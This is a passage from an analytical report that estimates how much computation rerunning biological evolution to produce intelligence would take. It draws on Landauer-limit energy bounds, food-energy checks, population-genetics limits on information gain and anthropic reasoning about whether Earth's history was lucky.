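Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world that could still produce intelligent life, and made little progress. They considered including only what human senses can detect, but this would leave out microbes, which greatly influenced human evolution. They also considered a smaller planet or a sealed dome. A smaller planet would have fewer organisms and so fewer mutations, and conditions inside a real dome would depend on the world outside it. They gave up partly because estimating the smallest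 sufficient world would mean speculating about what evolution might have needed, whereas the evolution anchor is meant to be based on what it actually took.

### The Landauer limit and Erdil's estimate

The Earth's energy supply limits how much computation evolution could have done, which gives another way to estimate it without counting neurons or atoms. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) gives the general formula: the number of biological operations per second cannot exceed the available power multiplied by the fraction that goes into the operations, divided by the energy each operation takes.

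The Landauer limit sets a minimum for the last of these numbers. To erase a bit, a computer sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two possible states become one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total disorder to decrease, so the computer has to compensate by releasing heat into its surroundings. It must release at least kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, or 27°C, this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The limit applies only when information is lost. In principle, a computer can move a bit elsewhere, or perform an operation that it could run backwards, without releasing any heat (Kurian 2025, *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*).

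Ege Erdil used this limit to estimate how much computation evolution could have performed, as Ahuja and Schmidt report. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules from the Sun each year and radiates as much back into space. He began with a temperature of 3 K, roughly that of outer space, at which erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-23 joules. The Earth's energy could then pay for about 10^47 erasures a year. He reduced this number in four steps:

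| Reason for the reduction | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 K | 2 |
| One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures | 2 to 3 |
| Real systems use more energy than the limit | 4 to 5 |
| Most of the Earth's energy does not go into evolution | 2 to 3 |

Erdil estimated 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The four reductions add up to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude, so the total could be anywhere from 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP (own calculation). His figure is near the top of this range, which makes sense for an upper limit.

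The second and third reductions imply that one FLOP takes between 3 × 10^-15 and 3 × 10^-13 joules. A human brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP, which is within that range (own calculations). So Erdil in effect assumed that living things compute about as efficiently as a human brain.

Some of the machinery in cells is much closer to the limit. According to *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells across the range of life* (2017), a cell uses about 26 times the theoretical minimum energy to add an amino acid to a protein. That minimum is a little over four times the energy needed to erase one bit, because the cell has to pick one of 20 amino acids (own calculation). Supercomputers are about 10^7 times above the limit, according to the same paper. If evolution's computation included building proteins, Erdil's third reduction would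 be too large by about three orders of magnitude, but the FLOP would then be an odd unit for measuring that computation.

It is also unclear whether the brain's energy use can set an upper limit on its equivalent in FLOP/s. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by the Landauer limit at body temperature gives about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second (own calculation). This matches the top of the range that Ahuja and Schmidt quote from Carlsmith's report and is seven million times his central figure. Carlsmith asked the physicist David Wolpert whether Landauer's principle could be used this way. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) records Wolpert's view that the brain has probably evolved to be highly efficient, because it uses so much energy, but that people are "basically clueless" about how it computes.

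### Ahuja and Schmidt's lower limits

Ahuja and Schmidt thought that the Landauer limit gave too high a figure, so they used the efficiency of people instead. They calculated the energy used per FLOP in two ways, dividing either the brain's power or the whole body's power, calculated from daily food intake, by the FLOP/s the brain performs. They reasoned that people turn energy into computation more efficiently than the Earth does on average, so applying human efficiency to the Earth's energy would still give an upper limit.

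| Method | Lower limit (FLOP) | Best guess (FLOP) | Upper limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole body | 1.8 × 10^35 | 1.8 × 10^37 | 1.7 × 10^40 |
| Brain | 1.7 × 10^36 | 8.7 × 10^37 | 6.1 × 10^40 |

Both upper limits are slightly below Cotra's figure, and the best guesses are more than 1,000 times below it. Ahuja and Schmidt did the work over two months at about ten hours a week, and published it as a draft that they may not have fully checked.

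Human efficiency alone gives a far larger number. At a brain's efficiency, Erdil's 4 × 10^24 joules a year for a billion years would power 2 × 10^47 FLOP (own calculation). Ahuja and Schmidt must therefore have assumed that only a tiny share of the energy went into computing, and the size of that share can be worked out from their results. Sunlight at the top of the atmosphere averages about 340 watts per square metre, or 1.7 × 10^17 watts for the whole Earth. Over Cotra's 10^16 seconds, that would power 8.67 × 10^46 FLOP at a brain's efficiency. The brain method's best guess, 8.67 × 10^37, is a billionth of that. For a body that uses 2,000 kilocalories a day, the total is 1.79 × 10^46 FLOP, and the best guess is again exactly a billionth of it. The upper limits are a little under a millionth of these totals (own calculations).

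Ahuja and Schmidt mention that clouds, air and dust reflect or absorb about half of all sunlight, but this explains only a factor of two in the reduction. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, opens with formulas that divide the energy by the energy per FLOP. Neither these formulas nor the draft is enough to reconstruct the reasons for the rest of the reduction.

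A billionth of the Earth's sunlight, about 170 megawatts, is too small a share. It would power fewer than nine million human brains. The animals alive today have about 3 × 10^23 neurons, so each neuron would have to run on about a 400,000th of the power of a human one. Even the share behind the upper limit in the brain method, about 120 gigawatts, is less than the 160 gigawatts that the brains of the 8 billion people alive today use (own calculations). Human brains were a negligible part of the total for most of history, so the upper limit may still hold for the past, but it is not a safe one.

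### A check from food

Nearly all the food that powers animals' nervous systems comes originally from plants and microbes that capture sunlight, so we can estimate evolution's computation without counting animals. If these plants and microbes burn half of the 200 gigatonnes of carbon they take up each year, the remaining 100 gigatonnes becomes new living matter, which contains about 4 × 10^21 joules at 40 kilojoules per gram of carbon.

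The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy although it is 2% of the body's weight, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025). Most animals have much smaller brains for their size, so the estimate below uses 3% for the brain's share of an animal's energy, with a range of 1% to 10%. This share is an assumption, as is the share of new living matter that animals eat. The range for FLOP per joule is Carlsmith's 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for a brain, divided by the brain's power use of 20 watts. All the calculations are this report's own.

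| Factor | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in new living matter (joules a year) | 4 × 10^21 | held fixed |
| Share that animals eat | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| Share of animals' energy that goes to nervous tissue | 3% | 1% to 10% |
| FLOP per joule | 5 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15 |
| Duration (years) | 6 × 10^8 | held fixed |
| Total FLOP | 4 × 10^41 | 4 × 10^38 to 4 × 10^44 |

The central value is four times Cotra's figure. This agreement is encouraging, but the two estimates are not fully independent, because both assume that a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s. The range assumes that all the errors go in the same direction, which is unlikely.

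In the central case, about two millionths of the Earth's sunlight powers nervous tissue. That is three times the share used for the upper limit in Ahuja and Schmidt's brain method and about 2,000 times the share used for their best guesses. Each of the 3 × 10^23 neurons gets about 1/180 of a human neuron's power (own calculations), which is plausible because most of them belong to tiny animals and have far fewer synapses than human neurons.

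Food also sets a firmer upper limit. If animals had eaten everything that plants and microbes left over, and had used all of its energy for their nervous systems, they could have performed about 10^44 FLOP in 600 million years at a human brain's efficiency, taken as 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts (own calculation). No animal could live like this, since it would have no energy left to move or grow. Erdil's 10^45 FLOP is ten times higher, so it is a safe upper limit on the computation nervous systems performed, unless the brain is much more efficient than assumed here.

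None of these limits applies to a rerun that simulates the animals' surroundings. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a process may take more energy than the process uses. For example, a river flows downhill without a computer, but a program that calculated the movement of every litre of its water would use energy at every step. The Earth's energy budget therefore limits how much computing animals did, but not how much computing it would take to simulate the Earth.

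### Counting everything that living things process

Some researchers have estimated how much information the whole of life processes, including plants and microbes. The table lists their figures as rates.

| Estimate | What counts as an operation | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Kurian, for neurons | One step of a neuron, at most 1,000 a second | 10^25 |
| Lloyd and Reilly | A molecular change with a biological function | 10^33 to 10^35 |
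| Landenmark and colleagues | Reading one letter of DNA into RNA | up to 10^39 |
| Kurian, for protein fibres | A change of state in fibres that ultraviolet light has excited | up to 10^41 |

Landenmark and colleagues estimated that living things contain 5.3 × 10^37 letters of DNA, about two-thirds of it in plants. They counted transcription, in which a cell reads DNA and makes a matching strand of RNA, often as the first step in making a protein, but not the copying of DNA when cells divide. Cells transcribe about 30 letters a second, so if every cell were reading all its DNA at once, the total would be 1.6 × 10^39 letters a second. They stressed that nobody knows how much DNA cells are reading at any moment. Well-fed *E. coli* bacteria read about a quarter of their genes, and the researchers expected the fraction to be far lower in nature.

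The energy supply allows only a tiny share of all DNA to be read at any moment. According to Kurian, the enzyme that reads DNA releases about 10 kT of heat at each step, or 4 × 10^-20 joules. Reading all DNA at once would then take about 7 × 10^19 watts, some 400 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Photosynthesis captures 10^14 to 10^15 watts, so even if life used all of that to read DNA, it could read at most about 2 × 10^34 letters a second, or one letter in 70,000 at any moment (own calculations). This limit is within the range of Lloyd and Reilly's estimate, which starts from the same energy supply.

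Kurian's larger figure concerns the protein fibres that give cells their shape. These fibres contain many molecules of tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light. His group found experimental signs that, at room temperature, many of these molecules can share a single photon and release it faster than one molecule would alone. He estimates that a bundle of fibres could perform up to 10^13 operations a second this way. He multiplied this by 100 fibres per cell and by the number of cells in all plants, animals, fungi and other organisms with complex cells, which gave about 10^41 operations a second. His maximum for the Earth's history is 10^60 operations.

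His inputs give 10^58 to 10^59, since the Earth is only about 1.4 × 10^17 seconds old (own calculation). The difference affects his main conjecture, that the number of operations life has performed is about the square root of the 10^120 that the whole observable universe could have performed. The rate is also a maximum speed, which a body could not sustain. By his figures, a human brain working at this rate might have to shed up to 10^5 watts of heat, 5,000 times the power it actually uses. The experiments show how the fibres respond to light, but not that cells use the response to process information.

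His smaller figure, for neurons, is more useful for estimating a rerun. Animals contain about 2 gigatonnes of carbon, and he assumed that 1% of it is in brains and that each neuron contains a billionth of a gram of carbon. This gives 2 × 10^22 neurons. At 1,000 operations a second each, they perform 2 × 10^25 operations a second (own calculation), about twice Cotra's figure for nematodes. His neuron count, which he based on the weight of animals instead of their number, is a fifteenth of the newer census's, and his rate per neuron is 30 times Cotra's. These differences roughly cancel, so the match with Cotra's total is partly luck.

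## How much of evolution's effort a search would need to repeat

Every total so far, whether it counts neurons, joules or molecules, includes much activity that did nothing to produce intelligence. A programmer who wanted only intelligence could leave much of it out. One way to estimate the saving is to list the ways natural selection is inefficient. Another is to calculate how few organisms selection would need to store the information in a human genome.

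### Where natural selection wastes effort

A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that these drawbacks may outweigh the benefits even where intelligence is useful. Intelligence is less useful in a deadly environment, because an animal that will probably die within weeks has little time to use what it learns. Weak selection for intelligence also slows later progress, since an improvement that depends on an earlier one cannot spread until the earlier one has. A programmer could strengthen this selection by making the simulated world safer.

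Some of evolution's effort also goes into traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. Evolution can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a very different design would be better. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers would notice this and get the search moving again, either by letting it explore more widely or by setting a series of gradually harder intelligence tests.

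Finally, mutations that have always been lethal keep arising, and natural selection makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. The fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* has a population of more than 10^14, according to *Previously unmeasured genetic diversity explains part of Lewontin’s paradox*. *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size* (Buffalo, 2021) gives animal mutation rates of between 10^-9 and 10^-8 per letter of DNA per generation. Any particular one-letter change therefore arises in more than 60,000 of these flies in every generation (own calculation). If the change is always lethal, a computer needs to test it only once.

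Shulman and Bostrom allowed for a total saving of 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and wrote that the argument from evolutionary algorithms might need a saving of as many as 30.

The larger figures are hard to believe. Their inputs imply 3 × 10^41 neuron-seconds for the history of nervous systems. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude would leave 3 × 10^16, less than four days of activity in one human brain, and a saving of 30 would leave three seconds (own calculations). A cleverer search could save that much only if it could judge candidates without letting them grow up. Shulman and Bostrom think a test could plausibly take far fewer operations than simulating a brain for a lifetime. But people need years of learning to show what their brains can do, so a test lasting a few seconds might miss the ability it was meant to find.

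### Effective population size

When a species dies out without descendants, whatever selection had built into its genome is lost. Apart from rare transfers of genes between species, the human genome holds the results of selection in a single chain of ancestral populations. The number of animals that contributed to the genome depends on how large those populations were.

In any finite population, some variants become common by luck because their carriers happened to leave more offspring. This random change, called genetic drift, is stronger in small populations. The effective population size is the size of an idealised population, in which every individual has the same chance of breeding, that would drift as much as the real one. It is usually smaller than the headcount.

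Biologists estimate effective population size from DNA. Two copies of a genome from the same population differ at some fraction of their letters, written π. Where selection has no influence, mutation adds differences and drift removes them, and the two balance when π is about four times the effective population size multiplied by the mutation rate. In *Drosophila simulans*, π is about 0.01. With the mutation rates Buffalo gives, this implies an effective size between 250,000 and 2.5 million, or at most one effective individual for every 40 million flies (own calculation).

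The figure for humans is much smaller. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) puts the breeding population at about 10,000 when language appeared, which some linguists place less than 200,000 years ago. Shulman and Bostrom's upper limit for the number of people before farming is 1,000 times as large.

The mismatch extends beyond flies and humans. Buffalo estimated the headcounts of 172 kinds of animal from their body size and geographical range, and these spanned 12 orders of magnitude, while their genetic diversity, π, spanned only three. Geneticists call this Lewontin's paradox. Population crashes explain part of it, as do breeding systems in which a few parents produce most of the next generation. In many marine animals, each female releases vast numbers of larvae, nearly all of which die, and the effective size can be between a hundredth and a millionth of the headcount. Selection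 on one gene also removes variation in the DNA next to it, but Buffalo calculated that even strong and frequent selection of this kind would not close the gap. *Seasonal fluctuations in fitness result in severe reductions in effective population size* simulated fruit flies and found that seasonal changes in selection reduced the effective size by about half, which is a small effect compared with the mismatch.

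In a population with an effective size of 10,000, drift overwhelms any selective advantage much smaller than about one part in 10,000. But a helpful mutation can arise in any member of a population, so 10^14 flies produce far more variants than their effective size suggests, although drift then eliminates most of the helpful ones.

### How much information selection can add in a generation

For a better version of a gene to replace a worse one, carriers of the worse version have to leave fewer offspring in each generation until none remain. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane found in 1957 that the total loss of offspring over the whole replacement depends mainly on how rare the better version was at the start, and hardly at all on how large its advantage is. If each individual carries one copy of the gene and one in 10,000 starts with the better version, the losses add up to about nine times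 the population (own calculation). A species can bear only so many losses in each generation, which limits how many genes it can replace at once.

Kimura, in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), used the loss of fitness from replacing genes to calculate how fast a population gains genetic information. He measured information in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so a feature that would arise by chance once in 1,024 times contains ten bits. He found that the gain is proportional to the loss of fitness. His typical value for that loss, 0.199, corresponds to about 0.29 bits per generation (own calculation). He concluded that higher animals had gained about 10^8 bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began.

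Worden had published a similar limit in 1995. He argued that if the average pair has N offspring, the species can gain at most about log2(N/2) bits per generation in the long run. If a pair has four offspring and two survive, the limit is one bit, because half of the offspring survive. Worden measured information in the animals' features instead of in their DNA. By this measure, a species in which everyone has blue eyes has one bit more than a species in which half have blue eyes and half have brown.

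David MacKay's 1999 model matched these limits for species that reproduce asexually but gave a much higher limit for species that reproduce sexually. Each genome in the model is a string of G letters, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good letters. In each generation, the population doubles and then the less fit half dies.

Suppose the genome's length, G, is 10,000 letters. Random genomes have 5,000 good letters on average, give or take 50, so killing the worse half raises the average by about 40 (own calculation). With sex, the children are new mixtures of their parents' genomes and vary about as much as the previous generation did, so the next round can gain nearly as much again. Without sex, the children are copies, so after a few rounds nearly all of them have the same genome and progress has to wait for new mutations. The gain with sex is on the order of the square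 root of G, which for a genome of 10^8 bits is about 10,000 bits per generation.

Worden thinks this result has no bearing on real animals, because it assumes that the effects of genes add up. Cells get energy through chains of reactions, each of which needs its own enzyme, and if one fails, the others are useless. A brain likewise needs many details to be right at once. He illustrates his own limit with a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. If it evolves in ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%, every stage takes about 130 generations to spread. All ten take about 1,300 generations, a rate of about 0.03 bits per generation.

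That calculation assumes that each stage has to wait for the one before. If the ten parts were useful separately, sexual reproduction could combine them while they were all still spreading, and the species would gain the 40 bits in about 130 generations (own calculation). The disagreement between Worden and MacKay therefore depends partly on how often a part is useful without the others, which also determines whether building in stages works.

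A more general analysis came from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They define information as the difference between what evolves with selection and what would have evolved by drift and mutation alone. If selection fixes 100 letters of DNA that would otherwise have been random, it has stored 200 bits, because there are four possible letters at each position. They proved that, in each generation,

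bits gained ≤ k × N × C

where N is the population size and k is 1 without sex and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C measures how unequal the chances of leaving offspring are. It is one bit if only the better half of the population breeds, and close to zero if everyone has almost the same chance.

The factor N makes this limit much higher than Worden's or Kimura's. A new variant that starts in one individual has a 1/N chance of taking over by drift alone. A slight advantage raises that chance, and the variant still spreads largely by drift, which requires almost no selection. Strong selection spreads the variant faster, but the extra speed stores no extra information. In the extreme case, only carriers breed and the variant takes over in one generation, which uses as many bits of selection as it stores in information. The earlier limits left out drift, so they gave only the stricter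 limit.

Hledík and colleagues also simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 separate genes under weak selection. Each gene held less than a tenth of a bit, but together they held 88 bits, and the selection needed to maintain that information was about a thousandth of a bit per generation. A little selection spread over many genes can therefore maintain a lot of information. This weakens a claim by Yudkowsky, who repeated the limit of one bit per generation for mammals in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* and argued that removing each harmful mutation takes one death. However much selection evolution needs to maintain information, a program needs none, because a computer can copy a genome without errors.

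### A minimum for the human genome

The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 pairs of letters, or 6 × 10^9 bits, but much of it has little or no function. Baum estimated the useful part at 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. The table shows how many generations and organisms it would take to store those 80 million bits in a population of 10,000 at each of the rates above. The figures for Hledík and colleagues' limit use their example of C = 0.03. The figures in the last two columns are this report's own calculations.

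| Limit | Bits per generation | Generations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimura's typical rate | 0.29 | 3 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^12 |
| One bit per generation | 1 | 8 × 10^7 | 8 × 10^11 |
| Hledík and colleagues | 600 | 1.3 × 10^5 | 1.3 × 10^9 |
| MacKay's model with sex | about 9,000 | about 9,000 | 9 × 10^7 |

About 3 × 10^30 animals have lived, so these minimums are 18 to 22 orders of magnitude below the actual total. Even if our ancestors had an effective population of a million throughout the 100 million generations that Worden allows for animal evolution, only 10^14 animals would have contributed to our lineage (own calculation).

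These figures are rough. At Kimura's rate, gaining 80 million bits would take about three times as many generations as Worden allows, though our ancestors gained some of those bits before there were animals. At either Kimura's rate or one bit per generation, a larger population would need more organisms to gain the same information. Under the limit of Hledík and colleagues it would not, because the bits gained rise in proportion to the population. The number of organisms needed then depends on the bits gained per organism, which is 0.06 in their example (own calculation). They calculated that at this rate a species could store information amounting to 10% of the human genome in about a million generations, but thought it unlikely that this had happened. Some selection was probably stronger and so needed more organisms per bit, and changing conditions may have undone earlier gains.

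Their limit also applies to genetic algorithms, where the population size is the number of fitness evaluations. A programmer could exceed 0.06 bits per evaluation for a while by selecting harder, but very strong selection uses up the variation that later progress depends on.

### Why the minimum is not the cost of a rerun

These limits describe how fast selection can store information when better variants are available, not how many attempts it takes to find those variants. If an improvement needs four bits to be right together, about one random attempt in 16 will succeed, and if it needs 40, about one in 10^12 will.

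The next table, calculated for this report, shows how much this matters. The calculations assume that evolution reached the 80 million bits in equal steps, that each step brought no benefit until all its bits were right, and that every organism was a fresh random attempt at the next step. They ignore the time each improvement takes to spread.

| Bits that must be right together | Number of steps | Attempts per step | Organisms in all |
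|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 × 10^7 | 16 | 3 × 10^8 |
| 20 | 4 × 10^6 | 10^6 | 4 × 10^12 |
| 40 | 2 × 10^6 | 10^12 | 2 × 10^18 |
| 80 | 10^6 | 10^24 | 10^30 |

The genome contains the same amount of information in every row, yet the number of organisms ranges from a few hundred million to about a third of all the animals that have ever lived. Real steps must have varied in size, and the largest would account for most of the total. A single step of 100 bits would take about 10^30 attempts. We can't tell how large the largest step was from the number of organisms or the number of bits in the genome, but if it was much larger than 100 bits, our ancestors were lucky to make it.

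Worden uses this kind of arithmetic to reject a theory by Noam Chomsky and three co-authors that a single event in the past 200,000 years gave humans the capacity for grammar. He calculates that if the change needed 24 bits at once, the chance of its appearing in a population of about 10,000 was one in 2,000. But he would dismiss an event only if its chance were below one in a billion, and this chance is far higher and arises again in every generation. Over 4,000 generations, or about 100,000 years, the expected number of appearances is two (own calculation). A population of that size can therefore make a jump of 24 bits, but a jump of 40 would take it more than two billion years at 25 years per generation (own calculation).

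The size of the genome may not be the right starting point. *Evolution and the structure of learning agents* (2012) notes that the smallest program that learns as well as an average person could differ greatly in size from the useful information in human DNA. A machine does not need instructions for building a liver, but some of what a brain needs may come from the chemistry of cells and the structure of the world, and a programmer would have to supply that separately.

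### Baum's argument that evolution did not search by brute force

Baum used his count of creatures to show that evolution could not have tried every possible genome. In the passage that Palermo quotes, Baum puts the count at about 10^35 and compares evolution to a search for the shortest computer program that produces a given result.

He then imagined a cleverer method that finds the best program of n bits after looking at only n^4 possibilities. For 80 million bits, that is about 4 × 10^31 possibilities (own calculation), well within his 10^35 but about 13 times the central estimate of the number of animals that have ever lived. The fourth power was only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. With n^3, the search would look at 5 × 10^23 possibilities, and with n^5, 3 × 10^39 (own calculations).

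Palermo suggests that hill climbing, which keeps any small change that helps, could be such a method if the program need not be the best possible. Baum explained that it works because each step changes one part of a complicated design and immediately tests whether the whole is better, so it is clear which change caused the improvement.

Baum also thought that evolution had improved its own method of searching. Animals have genes that control other genes, including the Hox genes, which help lay out the body. One of these control genes, *ey*, acts as an instruction to build an eye at a particular place. Once such genes exist, a small mutation can produce an extra eye, longer legs or a larger brain, whereas most random changes to DNA achieve nothing useful. He argued that selection favours this kind of organisation because the species that survived repeated upheavals were those that could adapt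 quickly. He also suggested that the division of genes into segments lets sexual reproduction swap whole working parts, though that idea was controversial when he wrote.

A well-organised genome makes the steps in the table above smaller. If it turned steps of 40 bits into steps of four, the number of organisms would fall by nearly ten orders of magnitude (own calculation). But by Baum's account, evolution took billions of years to produce structures such as the Hox genes. Someone who started a rerun with the first nervous systems would have to provide an equally good way of encoding brains. With a poor encoding, the rerun might need far more organisms than the original history did, even with all the wastes removed.

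Worden's view of the human brain fits Baum's idea that evolution can change the scale of a design without redesigning it. The brain has grown rapidly for only about two million years. Worden counts this as 10,000 generations, but at 25 years each it would be 80,000. Even at three bits per generation, all going into the brain, that is 240,000 bits, or about 2% of the 10 million bits he allows for the design of any animal's brain (own calculations). He concludes that the human brain is mostly a larger version of other primates' brains. In that case, nearly all the difficult searching happened before there were humans. But his conclusion depends on the strict limit on bits per generation. At 600 bits per generation, 80,000 generations could have stored 48 million bits (own calculation), more than half of Baum's figure for the whole genome.

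### Learning within a lifetime

A human brain has at least 10^14 synapses, so 80 million bits of genome is less than one bit per million synapses (own calculation). Anthony Zador and Alexei Koulakov of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory have suggested that this shortage is an advantage, because animals have to adapt and learn when their genome is too small to specify the brain's wiring.

If most of what a brain knows comes from learning, evolution only had to find a good way of learning. Steven Byrnes argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that the genome is like the code for training an AI program, and a lifetime is like the training itself. Human programmers write that code, so in his comparison they replace evolution altogether. On this view, rerunning evolution would use a great deal of computation to write a fairly short program.

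Baum thought that evolution did most of the learning. Adults can take up cycling or medicine at 40 but cannot learn a new language as effortlessly as a child does, and children whose parents speak only a simplified mixture of languages will turn it into a full language. He took this as evidence that human genes contain detailed preparation for language, so that children mostly learn labels for concepts they are already equipped to form. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* presents the two views as near opposites and takes this as a sign that the science is at an early stage. Baum's examples show that genes affect when and how people learn, but they don't show how many bits of the genome this takes.

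Learning can also make evolution's search easier. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed this in a 1987 model in which each connection in a simple brain is either fixed by a gene or left open for the animal to learn. Suppose that 20 settings must all be right before an animal gains anything. If genes fix them all, only about one random genome in a million succeeds. If genes fix ten and leave ten open, about one animal in 1,000 has the fixed ones right, and it can find the others by trying about 1,000 combinations during its life (own calculation). Animals born with more of the right settings learn faster and leave more offspring, so later generations are born with more of them. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. *How to Shift Bias* describes it as a gradual shift from weak inborn tendencies to strong ones.

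In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) studied how simulated evolution can prepare neural networks to learn faster. The journal's editors called the work useful but its evidence incomplete.

In the example with 20 settings, learning reduces the number of animals from a million to 1,000, but each animal then tries about 1,000 combinations if the unsuccessful ones search as long as the successful ones. The total is still about a million trials (own calculation). Computation begins to fall only when later generations inherit some of the answers. A rerun that relies on learning could therefore need far fewer lives without a proportional reduction in computation.

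## Whether one Earth's history is enough

Every civilisation that evolved will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, even in Shulman and Bostrom's extreme case, where this happens on only one in every 10^1000 planets with life. This bias is an observation selection effect.

If intelligence rarely evolves and Earth was lucky, its totals of lives and computation are enough only for a lucky run. A computer that performed the 10^41 FLOP of Cotra's evolution anchor would then probably produce worms, insects and fish but not human-level intelligence. Getting intelligence reliably would require simulating evolution on a vast number of planets, which Shulman and Bostrom say could take many orders of magnitude more computation. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* points out that Earth may instead have been unlucky and that intelligence could have evolved much more quickly,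 in which case the totals are too high.

Shulman's lecture slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* compare intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins have sonar, but people could evolve on a planet without it. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably not find it on their planet, so finding it is evidence that it isn't that hard to evolve. Human intelligence doesn't provide the same evidence, because people would find it on their planet however hard it was to evolve.

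### Reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether people can infer anything from the fact that they exist. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), a person should reason as if they were a random member of the set of all observers of their kind, called the reference class. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), a person's existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. In practice, people who accept SIA use it together with SSA.

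Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. One of these people, who knows all this, finds she is in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

With SSA alone, she gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each before she sees her number. A number from 1 to 10 was certain if the coin landed heads, but had a probability of only 1% if it landed tails. Seeing the number therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101, or about 99%.

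With SIA, she starts out believing that tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because tails would have created 100 times as many people. Her room number then favours heads by a factor of 100, as before, so she ends up with a probability of 1/2 for each.

If the reference class is civilisations, SSA gives no reason to think evolution is easy rather than hard, because in either case every civilisation comes from a planet where evolution succeeded. SSA does allow inferences about traits that observers don't need. If echolocation evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers, finding it on Earth multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis against the first by 100.

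Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), evolution is almost certainly easy rather than extremely hard. If evolution succeeds on most planets, there are about 10^1000 times as many civilisations as in the extreme case, so SIA makes easy evolution 10^1000 times as likely relative to that case. Biological evidence could hardly change this. Even if it favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, easy evolution would still be ahead by a factor of 10^976 (own calculation).

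Many people distrust SIA because it settles a question in biology almost without looking at any organisms. SIA also implies that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to an infinite universe full of observers like us must become certain that it exists. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, add that a bizarre theory could overcome any initial implausibility by including enough observers, for example by giving every planet an enormous number of copies on "other planes".

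Even SIA does not imply that a single Earth is enough. Shulman and Bostrom point out that our civilisation arose late and that we see no sign of others. If intelligence evolved quickly on most planets, few civilisations would have arisen as late as ours, and earlier ones might have colonised the Earth. They conclude that SIA allows intelligence to evolve some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system, provided that civilisations still claim most of the resources that could support observers. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in 10^20, that condition could hold if civilisations spread far enough (own inference), and a rerun would still need a large correction for luck.

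A recent alternative gives the same answer as SSA on this question. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, calculate the probability that a particular person exists and is the one selected from all observers. Their example is a woman called Alice, born in Wales, who knows nothing about the populations of Wales and the United States. A larger Welsh population makes it more likely that she exists, and a larger combined population makes it less likely that she is the one selected, so only the Welsh share of the total matters. If she starts by treating every share as equally likely, her birth raises the probability that Wales is the larger country from 1/2 to 3/4. Applied to evolution, the same calculation multiplies by the number of civilisations and then divides by it, so an observer's existence favours neither easy nor hard evolution (own inference).

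*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) takes the opposite view for the origin of life. It argues that we should judge the evidence from before life began, when the Earth was a typical lifeless planet, and that life's later appearance is then strong evidence that life starts easily. Its weak point is the choice of planet, because nobody picked out the Earth in advance and we consider it now only because life arose here.

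### Clever animals outside the human line

Under SSA, the useful evidence comes from events that were not necessary for people to exist. Shulman and Bostrom looked at convergent evolution, in which lineages independently develop the same ability.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system, and nematodes descend from it too. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, memory, visual communication and tool use. The line leading to crows and ravens split from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to great apes in intelligence.

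Suppose that only one in a million planets with such wormlike animals ever produced anything as clever as an octopus. People would still be certain to find one clever lineage, their own, but the chance of finding another would be only about one in a million if the lineages were independent (own calculation). The octopus is therefore strong evidence against such a hypothesis, and crows and elephants add to it.

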